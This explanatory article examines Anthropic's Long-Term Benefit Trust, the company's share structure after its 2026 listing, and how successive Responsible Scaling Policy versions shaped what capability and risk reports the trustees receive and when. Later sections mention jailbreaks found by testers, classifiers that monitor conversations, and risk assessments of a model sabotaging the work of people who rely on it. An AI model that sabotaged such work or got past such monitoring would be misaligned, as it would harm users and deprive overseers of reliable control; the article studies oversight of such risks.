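# Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its access to information about AI capabilities and risks

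## What the trust is and how Anthropic is governed

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude family of artificial intelligence (AI) models. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trust has up to five trustees, who hold no equity in the company but elect most of its board of directors through a single Class T share, which has no claim on Anthropic's profits. The trust kept its power over the board when Anthropic's stock began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026.

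Anthropic has also promised to give the trustees its written assessments of what its models can do and what harm they could cause. The trustees' ability to act on these assessments depends on the law that governs Anthropic, the terms of the trust, and the powers that founders and investors hold.

### A company with a public purpose

In an ordinary American corporation, stockholders elect a board of directors, and the board chooses the chief executive and oversees management. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it pointed out that this arrangement ties directors closely to stockholders, because only stockholders can elect directors, remove them or sue them for breach of duty, and companies often pay directors in stock.

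A public benefit corporation is a Delaware legal form whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into the company's certificate of incorporation (the charter). The charter is filed in Delaware, and it also creates the company's share classes and sets their rights. The purpose in Anthropic's charter is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The wording has changed once. Willison (2026), a software developer who looked through copies of the charter from 2021 to 2024, found that the earliest version referred to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement".

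Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in May 2024 that the public benefit corporation form gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". Directors have to consider the public's interests, but they decide how much weight to give them, and Israel knew of no way for the public to sue them for giving too little. In practice, stockholders would find it harder to sue a board that put safety ahead of profit. This protects cautious directors already on the board but doesn't make it more likely that such directors are chosen.

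### Why the founders wanted trustees without a stake

The argument for going further rests on externalities. An externality is a transaction's cost or benefit to people who had no part in it, such as the harm from pollution. Anthropic reasoned in 2023 that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company for compensation for the costs it imposes on them, but the general public has no contract through which to do so. The larger the externalities, then, the worse a board that answers only to stockholders will serve the public. Anthropic expected AI's externalities to be larger than those of any earlier technology, ranging from national security risks, economic disruption and threats to humanity to enormous benefits for health and safety. It also thought that the laws and social norms that restrain other hazardous industries had not yet caught up with AI.

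Israel told TIME that a company profits from having the best model on the market for longer, while its safety researchers grow more confident in a model the longer they can test it before release. Anyone who owns stock therefore has a reason to prefer an earlier release. The trustees are kept from having a financial stake so that they don't share that reason, though this also leaves them without a financial reason to work hard at the job.

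Anthropic did not expect this conflict to come up often. It wrote that safety and commercial success mostly support each other, since safety research needs frontier models and frontier models need revenue. It had extreme events in mind for the trust, and wrote that the trust would stay out of ordinary commercial strategy. In its example, the trust could make sure Anthropic's leaders had an incentive to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, instead of putting first place in the market above everything else.

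### How Anthropic set up the trust

The idea for the trust dates from 2021, when Anthropic's first investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would not elect a director until 2023. In the meantime, the company and its lawyers looked for weaknesses in the design. At the close of the Series C funding round, Anthropic amended its charter to create the Class T stock and issued it to the trust. Series C and later investors gained a new board seat to fill at the same time. The round raised $450 million in May 2023, according to CNA's *Anthropic's path from AI startup to industry-defining IPO*.

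The trust was to choose one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, and then three, as time passed or as Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explains the trust's legal form. All three are outside counsel to Anthropic and helped design the trust, so they present the company's view but know the mechanics firsthand. In most trusts, trustees manage property for particular beneficiaries, who can sue them for managing it badly. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which Delaware law permits and which has a purpose instead of beneficiaries. That purpose mirrors Anthropic's own. The trustees must use their powers to see that the company combines profit with its mission and with the interests of the people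 it affects.

Because the trust has no beneficiary who can sue, someone else must be able to enforce that purpose against the trustees. The trust agreement, the contract that sets the trustees' duties and powers, gives this right to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company for long enough. Morley and colleagues mention no such right for members of the public. The trust therefore has the same gap that Israel described in the public benefit corporation, even though Anthropic created the trust to make up for that gap.

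The trustees elect and remove certain directors and advise the company. Libnanews, in *Anthropic*, reports that the final prospectus distinguishes these jobs from setting strategy, which the directors do, and from running the business day to day. Anthropic hoped in 2023 that its board would benefit from the trustees' knowledge of AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. But the board can ignore their advice, so any binding power the trust has comes from electing and removing directors.

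In late 2023, an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap, for *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee. NDTV Profit, in *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, reached the same conclusion about the chief executive from the 2026 prospectus. Trustees who wanted a new chief executive would therefore have to elect directors who wanted one too.

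People were asking because OpenAI had just dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and taken him back five days later. The board that dismissed him, in November 2023, had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, and he returned after a campaign by Microsoft, other investors and the staff. Israel assured Anthropic's worried investors and clients that nothing similar could happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor with whom Anthropic had spoken while designing the trust, told TheWrap that she thought it could. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the OpenAI directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, wrote in an article quoted by TIME that without outside oversight, self-regulation by AI companies "will end up unenforceable", especially under the pressure of immense profits. Anthropic called its trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to offer it to others as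 a model.

### Who holds which shares after the listing

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June 2026 and filed publicly on 26 October. The offering was the largest on record. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that the company sold 956.4 million shares and its co-founders sold 23.6 million, at $83 each. The shares came to $81.3 billion, and a private sale to companies including Google and Microsoft brought in another $26 billion. Anthropic's valuation was roughly $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis.

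The buyers received very little control for their money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus, describes five classes of common stock. In the table, "general matters" are matters that go to stockholders as a whole, including the election of every director not allotted to the trust.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and other stockholders | One per share on general matters | Full |
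| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| F | Founder LLC, the seven co-founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes the Class T directors; no vote on general matters | None |

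Class N shares generally become Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. The "none" in the last row is a small change from the early days, when Morley and colleagues described the Class T shares' financial claim as very small.

The Class F share is the main rival to the trust's share. It carries no fixed number of votes. Libnanews explains that if Anthropic issues more Class A stock, the Class F share's voting weight rises to keep it at 50.1%. *Anthropic IPO*, in Financial Express, notes that all Class A holders together therefore have 49.9%, however many shares they buy. Inside Founder LLC, each co-founder has one vote and a majority normally decides, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, does not control the 50.1% alone. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes are generally divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes.

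If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, this arrangement ends after another 450 days, when Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it. The trust would keep its right to appoint directors, and the Class A holders would decide the rest.

The board has seven seats, and the trust fills four of them through its Class T share, according to The Tech Portal. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls one of those four seats "trickier" than the others. The other three are filled by a general vote, in which Founder LLC has the decisive say.

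Because the trust alone can elect most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some of the usual requirements for independent directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the nominations and corporate governance committee. Anthropic designed the trust's control of the board as a check on the company, but that control also exempts the company from a more conventional check. The board also has a safety and risk committee, which had two members at the time of the October filing: the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

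Anthropic warns investors that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, even in the long term. The warning appears in a passage of the filing quoted in the Straits Times article *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

The trustees learn about dangerous models largely through the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. An executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer runs the policy and makes decisions under it with the chief executive. Anthropic has revised the policy repeatedly. Under the 2024 and 2025 versions, its staff wrote capability reports, in which they made the case that a model had or had not reached a dangerous level of ability. The version in force since February 2026 calls instead for risk reports, which are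 periodic assessments of the risks from Anthropic's models. Anthropic promises in the policy to share such reports with the board and the trust.

### Four things that oversight needs

A promise to share reports with the trustees is an information right, which means they are entitled to be told something. It gives them real oversight only if four conditions are met.

The trustees must receive the information in full, and early enough to act on it. They can still learn from a report that arrives after a model's release, but they can no longer affect that release.

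The trustees also have to understand the information they receive. They do this work part-time, while the people who write the reports test models for a living. A trustee who cannot tell a strong safety argument from a weak one has to rely on the judgment of the report's writer, who works for the company the trustees oversee.

The trustees also need some way to change what Anthropic does. Suppose the company concludes that a new model is safe to release, and the trustees read the report and disagree. If they have only a right to be notified, Anthropic can release the model over their objections, whereas a right to approve would let them block the release. The protection that Anthropic wrote into the Class T stock in 2023 is a right to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. To stop such an action against the board's will, the trustees would have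 to use their power over directors before the action was taken.

Finally, the trustees' powers have to be hard to take away, because trustees who expect to lose them the first time they use them may choose not to use them. From the start, Anthropic included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders (well over half the vote) change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. thezvi reads the 2026 prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

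## Capability reports and who received them, 2023 to 2025

The trustees have had a right to information since the first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level paired a set of dangerous abilities with the precautions they required. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe, meaning something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic promised to pause a model's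 training if it came close to ASL-3 before the matching precautions were ready.

Staff would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. Effective compute is roughly the computing power needed to train the model if training methods had not improved. Anthropic promised to share the results "promptly" with its governing bodies, including the board and the trust. The Responsible Scaling Officer would also send both bodies a quarterly report on how the company was carrying out the policy, including any deficiencies, and would report any substantial failure sooner.

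The promise covered every round of tests, whether or not Anthropic released the model. But the policy set no deadline beyond "promptly" and didn't require Anthropic to share the results before release, so the trustees could have received them after customers were already using the model. It was also unclear how much they would get, since "results" could mean the full test data or a page of scores.

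A low score can mean either that a model lacks a skill or that the testers failed to draw it out. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing skills out, such as having the model reason step by step before answering. The company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, and said it had disclosed the gaps in its internal capability report. Trustees who saw only the scores would not have known about the gaps. Anthropic did not say whether the trustees had received the report or only the scores.

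### A report's path under version 2

Capability reports became a formal requirement on 15 October 2024, when version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2024) presents the new version as a more flexible way of managing risk that keeps the company's commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

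Version 2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) set two capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A model would reach the weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would reach the AI research threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speed up AI development. The term ASL (AI Safety Level) now referred to safeguards instead of models. All of Anthropic's models had ASL-2 safeguards at the time, and a model at either threshold would need at least ASL-3 security.

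A capability report starts with a preliminary check, in which staff compare a model with the last one that went through a full assessment. They begin a new full assessment if the model is "notably more capable", which in practice means a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. The Responsible Scaling Officer can also order a full assessment at any time. The interval had previously been three months, but Anthropic said it doubled this because the shorter interval forced its teams to focus on frequent testing instead of improving their tests.

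The full assessment has four parts. Staff map the most likely ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe. They run tests that should give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills. They try to get the best possible performance out of it, using versions without safety training, because an attacker might get past the model's refusals or steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Finally, they informally forecast how much the results could improve before the next round. The testing and the decision that follows should "ideally" take about a month.

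Anthropic then compiles the capability report, though the policy does not say who writes it. The report contains the findings, an argument that the model is still far enough below the threshold, and recommendations about deployment. The policy's glossary describes it as a document "attesting" that the model is far enough away. The report is therefore an argument for one conclusion, and the policy does not require anyone to write a counterargument.

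Anthropic promises to ask for comments from internal teams who know the work and from outside experts, and these comments are supposed to provide criticism. They are generally meant to improve the company's methods for next time, so they can arrive after the decision. The executives will "likely" ask for feedback before deciding only on "high-stakes issues".

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the report and make what the policy calls the "ultimate determination". If they decide to deploy the model, they must share their decision, the capability report and any feedback with the board and the trust "before moving forward". If nobody has given feedback by then, the trustees receive the company's argument without any criticism of it.

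For the trustees this was a clear improvement on version 1, at least for models that Anthropic wanted to release, because they would now get a reasoned document with its evidence before the release. But version 2 dropped the quarterly report to the trust, and the Responsible Scaling Officer's updates on breaches of the policy go only to the board. Anthropic did not include this in the list of notable changes at the end of the document.

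### Which decisions the duty covered

The duty to share did not apply to every model or every decision. Under version 2, it depended on what the company had found and what it wanted to do next:

| Situation | What the board and the trust receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| The model is not notably more capable than the last one fully assessed | Nothing required | No rule |
| The model is far enough below the thresholds, and the executives decide to deploy it | Decision, capability report, feedback | Before moving forward |
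| The model needs ASL-3 safeguards, and the executives find them good enough to proceed | Decision, safeguards report, feedback | Before moving forward |
| ASL-3 safeguards are not ready, and the executives approve interim measures | The plan for those measures | No time given |
| Interim measures are not enough, and Anthropic withdraws the model or deletes its weights | Nothing required | No rule |

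Claude Opus 4.1, an update to Claude Opus 4, is an example of the first row. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* states that the model met neither criterion for being notably more capable than its predecessor, so the policy required no new evaluations. Anthropic ran some automated tests voluntarily. Because no assessment was required, no capability report was either, and the trustees had no right to receive one before the release. Small updates probably carry less risk than new models, which is a reasonable argument for the exemption. But Anthropic's staff decide whether an update is small, and they are not required to share that judgment with the trustees.

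The safeguards report in the third row is required when Anthropic cannot show that a model is far enough below a threshold and must therefore treat it as having crossed that threshold. For each set of safeguards the model requires, staff write a report arguing that the safeguards are good enough. They also do a follow-up capability assessment to check that the model does not need even stronger protection. The same two executives make the decision.

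In the October 2024 text, the passage on this decision required the executives to share the underlying "Capability Report" with the trust, although, according to the glossary, the trust would receive both kinds of report. The wording looks like it was copied by mistake from the earlier passage. Anthropic changed it to "Safeguards Report" in version 2.1, effective 31 March 2025, but did not list the correction among its changes. The mistake probably had no practical effect, because Anthropic had not yet released a model with ASL-3 safeguards.

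The duty was weaker for interim measures, which are temporary substitutes that are faster or simpler to put in place than the full safeguards. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* noted this difference in its summary of version 2. Under the policy's wording, the executives "will share their plan" with the board and the trust, but they need not do so before acting on it. Yet Anthropic created the trust for this kind of situation, in which a company has a dangerous model and unfinished safeguards.

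Version 2 set no threshold for cyberattacks, which left a similar gap. Anthropic promised to test its models' hacking abilities and to document important findings alongside its capability reports. But the tests could take place after deployment, so the trustees had no guarantee of seeing the findings before a release.

They also had no right to a report when the executives decided against deploying a model that was safely below the thresholds. Under version 1, they would have received the model's test results. These would be useful even with no release to prevent, because a series of them would show how quickly the company's models were approaching a threshold.

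### What the trustees could do with a report

The policy set no minimum reading time, so the executives could have sent the trustees a long technical report an hour before a launch and still met the requirement to share it "before moving forward". The policy also let the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive resolve its unintended ambiguities, so the two people who decided on a release could also decide what "before moving forward" meant.

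The trustees also had no right to question the staff who ran the tests or to see the raw results. The glossary says that a capability report includes procedures, results and other relevant evidence, but Anthropic's staff choose what to put in. The policy does suggest that the trustees get the full report, because it allows the company to redact the versions it gives to most of its staff but mentions no redactions for the board or the trust.

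The trustees could not block or delay a release under the policy. The executives had to share a decision they had already made, and they did not have to wait for a reply. When Anthropic published the first version, it compared the policy to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before they bring a product to market. The testing is comparable, but Anthropic's own executives approve its models, while a new aircraft design needs a regulator's certificate before an airline can carry passengers in it.

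There are reasons not to give the trustees a veto. A part-time body that had to approve each launch would soon become involved in the ordinary commercial decisions that Anthropic wanted it to stay out of. The board also receives the same documents at the same time, and directors have authority over the chief executive that trustees lack, so a trustee alarmed by a report could call a director. But the trustee would need enough time to read the report, understand the problem and persuade the board, and the policy did not guarantee any.

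### Consultation on changes to the policy

The trust also had a role when Anthropic wanted to change the rules. Under the 2023 version, changes needed the board's approval "following consultation with" the trust. In version 2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust. The 2023 wording made it clearer that the board had to hear from the trustees before it voted. Neither version required the board to follow the trustees' advice or Anthropic to publish it, and neither set how much notice the trustees would get.

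In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Anthropic described the policy as a formal directive of its board, which is "ultimately" accountable to the trust. But when Anthropic first adopted the policy, the trust was not yet due to elect most of the directors, so the trustees could not count on a majority they had chosen to take their advice.

Consultation also covered less after 2024. Version 1 of the policy contained specific tests, so replacing one could require changing the policy, which needed board approval and consultation with the trust. Version 2 let staff choose the tests. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. One shortfall it acknowledged in October 2024 was that it had replaced some placeholder tests of a model's ability to work autonomously without updating the policy, although the old text could be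 read as requiring an update. Anthropic believed the new tests were better, and they may well have been. But the choice of tests strongly affects what a capability report can find, and the trust no longer had a formal say in it.

The trust kept its say over larger matters. Under a footnote to the rule on changes, Anthropic might lower the safeguards it requires of itself if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without comparable safeguards, because Anthropic's own models would then add little to the overall risk. It would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The footnote is attached to the rule on changes, which suggests that Anthropic would treat lowering its safeguards as a policy change, so the board would have to consult the trust first.

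A much smaller change took effect on 14 May 2025, in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. ASL-3 security aims to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights. Previously, it covered all insiders except highly sophisticated ones who worked for a foreign state or were otherwise compromised by one. The new version also excluded any "sophisticated" insider, meaning someone who has access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic argued that the weapons threshold concerned many people obtaining an unprotected model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. The board had to consult the trust about the change. Anthropic published its reasons but not the trustees' advice.

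### The release of Claude Opus 4

That same month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had begun preparing for them with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the weapons threshold that ASL-2 safeguards were sufficient, but it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic therefore decided to give its next and most advanced model ASL-3 safeguards even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary.

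The evaluations of Claude Opus 4 in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) included trials of how much the model helped people to acquire biological weapons, long virology tasks, and attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders. Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of these evaluations, and some of the outside experts who tested it reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution and kept testing. It did rule out a need for ASL-4. Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

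Under the policy, the trustees should have received the following before Opus 4 came out: the safeguards reports, the capability report from the follow-up assessment, the executives' decision, and any internal or external feedback.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* also announced and explained the decision to the public, and the longer report described the safeguards in detail. To prevent misuse, Anthropic had trained AI models called classifiers to monitor conversations with Claude and block certain information about biological weapons. To prevent theft of the model's weights, it had added more than 100 security controls, including a rule that a second person must authorize an employee's access. Anthropic also published a separate report on the safeguards against misuse.

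Anthropic disclosed some of the weak points. It expected its first attempt at ASL-3 to be imperfect, and its testers had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, for which it said it had identified fixes. Its limits on how fast data could leave its secure systems, which make it harder to steal large files such as model weights, were still "preliminary". Security and related roles made up 5.2% of its employees, near the bottom of the 5–10% range expected under its policy. A trustee could reasonably have wanted to ask about any of these points, though none of them shows that the release was a mistake. Anthropic withheld details of the attacks that worried it most, to avoid helping anyone attempt them, so outsiders cannot fully judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

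Anthropic did not mention the board or the trust in the announcement or in the body of the longer report. These documents do not show whether the trustees received the internal reports, how long they had to read them, or whether they asked questions or objected. It is also unclear whether the trustees would have heard if Anthropic had later removed the ASL-3 safeguards, which it said it might do if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. The duty to share applied to decisions to proceed with deployment, and Opus 4 was already on the market.

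The policy did not require Anthropic to announce that it had shared anything, so its silence is not evidence that it broke the policy. Version 2 calls for a third party to assess, about once a year, whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedural commitments. Sharing reports with the trust seems to be one of them, but the policy does not list which commitments the review must cover or require Anthropic to publish the findings.

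## Risk reports under the policy in force since February 2026

Anthropic replaced capability reports with risk reports on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. The company now publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models as a group. It no longer has to send the trustees a document about a new model before releasing it. Anthropic has since revised the policy four times, most recently in version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026.

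In a capability report, Anthropic argued that one model was still safely below a threshold. In a risk report, it must also describe how a catastrophe might happen, its safeguards, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk. The report must cover at least four dangers. The first is that a model might help people make known chemical or biological weapons, which version 2 of the policy already covered. The second is that it might stand in for the few experts who could develop new ones. The third is misalignment, in which a model that people rely on heavily sabotages their work and makes a later catastrophe more likely. The fourth is automated research, in which AI takes over or greatly speeds up the work of top research teams, including those that build AI. Cyberattacks still have no threshold of their own.

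Version 3 also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals for improving the company's safety work. Anthropic shares it with the board, the trust and all full-time employees, and publishes a redacted version. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program combined, which rewards outsiders for finding them. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October 2026. The trustees can use the roadmap to see whether safety work is on schedule, but Anthropic sets the goals, can change them, and judges for itself whether it has met them.

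### How Anthropic writes and shares a risk report

Each report describes the company's models as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. It includes every model available to the public on that date. It also includes a model used only inside Anthropic if the company determines that the model's risks of misalignment or automated research are significantly greater than those in earlier reports. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is included automatically.

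Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report. They ask colleagues to look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and "usually" ask trusted outsiders too. Staff may now use internal comments to improve the current report as well as the next one. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then read the report and the comments. As before, they decide whether the assessment is good enough and what to develop or deploy.

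The executives have to inform the board and the trust only after approving the report. Anthropic promises that the executives "will promptly share their decision(s), the underlying Risk Report, and internal feedback". Version 2 required them to share their decision "before moving forward" with a deployment, but version 3.4 has no equivalent requirement. The promise also omits external feedback, which the trustees were entitled to see under version 2.

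If Anthropic releases a model between reports that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analyzed, it must publish an analysis of the new model. For an internal model with significantly greater risks, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the risks are greater. The policy does not require Anthropic to send these analyses to the trustees first, so the trustees had no right to a written assessment before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

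Since version 3.2 of the policy, effective 29 April 2026, Anthropic has promised to "regularly brief" the trust on model training, evaluations, safeguards and risk analyses. A briefing could come before a release, and the trustees could presumably ask questions, but "regularly" could mean weekly or twice a year.

Anthropic decides what to redact from the public version. It may remove material to comply with the law, protect trade secrets or someone's privacy, or keep dangerous information from spreading, but it must disclose that each redaction exists. At least 200 employees must receive the full report. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to get it, but most of them now get a version with minimal redactions. The policy mentions no redactions for the board or the trust.

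### The trust's new powers

Version 3 gives the trustees their first power under the policy to withhold approval. It applies when Anthropic makes a marginal-risk argument, as in version 2's footnote on competitors, that its own models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. If this argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI, describes the condition more broadly, as a decision based partly on marginal risk.

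This power depends on how Anthropic justifies its decision. If executives rate a risk as low, they don't need to compare their models with a competitor's, so they don't need the trust's approval. Trustees who think the rating is too low cannot use this power to challenge it. The policy also doesn't cover what would happen to a model already in use if the trustees refused approval.

Version 3.2 also requires Anthropic to arrange an outside review of a risk report, or of parts of it, whenever the trust requests one, and the trust must approve the reviewers. The reviewers must be experts in testing for dangerous abilities, with no financial interest in Anthropic and good reasons to be candid. They receive the report with only the redactions that Anthropic needs to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They assess whether it contains enough information, its reasoning is sound, and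 the redactions in the public version are reasonable. This is probably the most useful change in version 3 for part-time trustees, because they no longer have to judge a technical argument alone.

If the trust makes no request, Anthropic must arrange a review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that the model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, which GovAI calls a very high bar. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The trust, the board or either executive can each decide alone that a report is significantly redacted.

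Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and asks them for public comments within 30 days. The trustees may therefore have the company's argument for more than a month before they see outside criticism of it. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and may later require this.

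### The dropped commitment to pause

Version 3 drops version 2.2's unconditional commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Under that commitment, Anthropic had to restrict deployment and further scaling if it could not meet the required standard.

Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving highly capable models. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither promise applies when several companies are close together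 and one of them is careless, although the pressure to cut corners would be greatest then.

Anthropic said explicitly in version 3.1 that it can still pause in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

Anthropic's main stated reason for the change is a collective action problem. The overall risk from AI depends on every developer, so if careful companies stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful ones would also lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also found that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid. It now publishes standards for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

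On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research. But it said that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgments than it would like. If Anthropic loosened the rule to keep it from applying, the immediate benefit was probably small, because the company had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that was similar to what the old policy would have required at that threshold. The longer-term benefit could be much larger, because the old commitment would have applied to every later threshold as well.

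Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, objected to the change in a public criticism of Anthropic, which thezvi summarizes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin said the company had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei replied that the new version of the policy was needed for flexibility. He argued that Anthropic has more influence over other companies' standards when it is at the frontier, and listed safety decisions that had cost it money. For example, Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks.

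The Mythos delay is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold back a product when no rule requires it to, but it doesn't answer Calvin's objection, because commitments matter most when executives would prefer not to delay. Commitments also matter to the trustees. Under version 2.2, a trustee who thought a model's safeguards were inadequate could tell the directors that releasing it would break the company's own policy. Version 3.4 lets executives acknowledge a serious risk, explain why they think the benefits justify it, and release the model without breaking any rule.

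### Versions 2.2 and 3.4 compared

The table sets out the main differences for the trustees.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | The board and the trust; most staff may get a redacted version | The board, the trust and at least 200 employees; other regular-clearance staff get minimal redactions, and the public gets a redacted version |
| Timing | Before Anthropic goes ahead with deploying a model that needed a full assessment | Promptly after the executives approve the report, regardless of when models come out |
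| Completeness | One model's abilities or safeguards, with internal and external feedback | All public models and the riskiest internal ones, with safeguards, remaining risk and benefits; internal feedback only |
| Outside review | Anthropic asks outside experts for comments | Mandatory if the trust asks, or if a significantly redacted report covers a highly capable model; otherwise a goal |
| Consequence of a bad finding | Stronger safeguards, adequate interim measures, or restrictions on deployment and scaling | The executives decide and explain; the board and the trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role; Anthropic promises delay in two situations only |

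The trustees now know more about Anthropic as a whole. In a risk report, Anthropic must address how risks from different models add up and whether it kept to the safeguards it described last time, neither of which a single capability report could show. It must also reexamine certain decisions to start using a model internally. But the trustees are less able to influence a particular release, because they may receive the relevant report months later and no longer have a firm rule to point to. The right to request a review partly makes up for this, but a review that takes a month is of little help if the model is due out in a week.

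### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, is the second under the new policy. It is 186 pages long and covers February to July, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Much of it concerns Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. This is an advantage of the new format, since a report limited to public releases would have left Model 2 out.

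Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low", after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. Any right to information is limited by what Anthropic itself knows. Trustees who read the February report could not have learned about the gap, because Anthropic's own staff had missed it. Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research "low", but according to the blog post it was less confident than before, partly because its best tests had become too easy for the models.

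The misalignment section contains eight main claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that shows up across many situations. Four arguments support this claim, based on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately designed the training to cause problems, the training of the models in question, and its alignment tests. Anthropic says that each argument on its own makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" only if they don't all share the same weakness.

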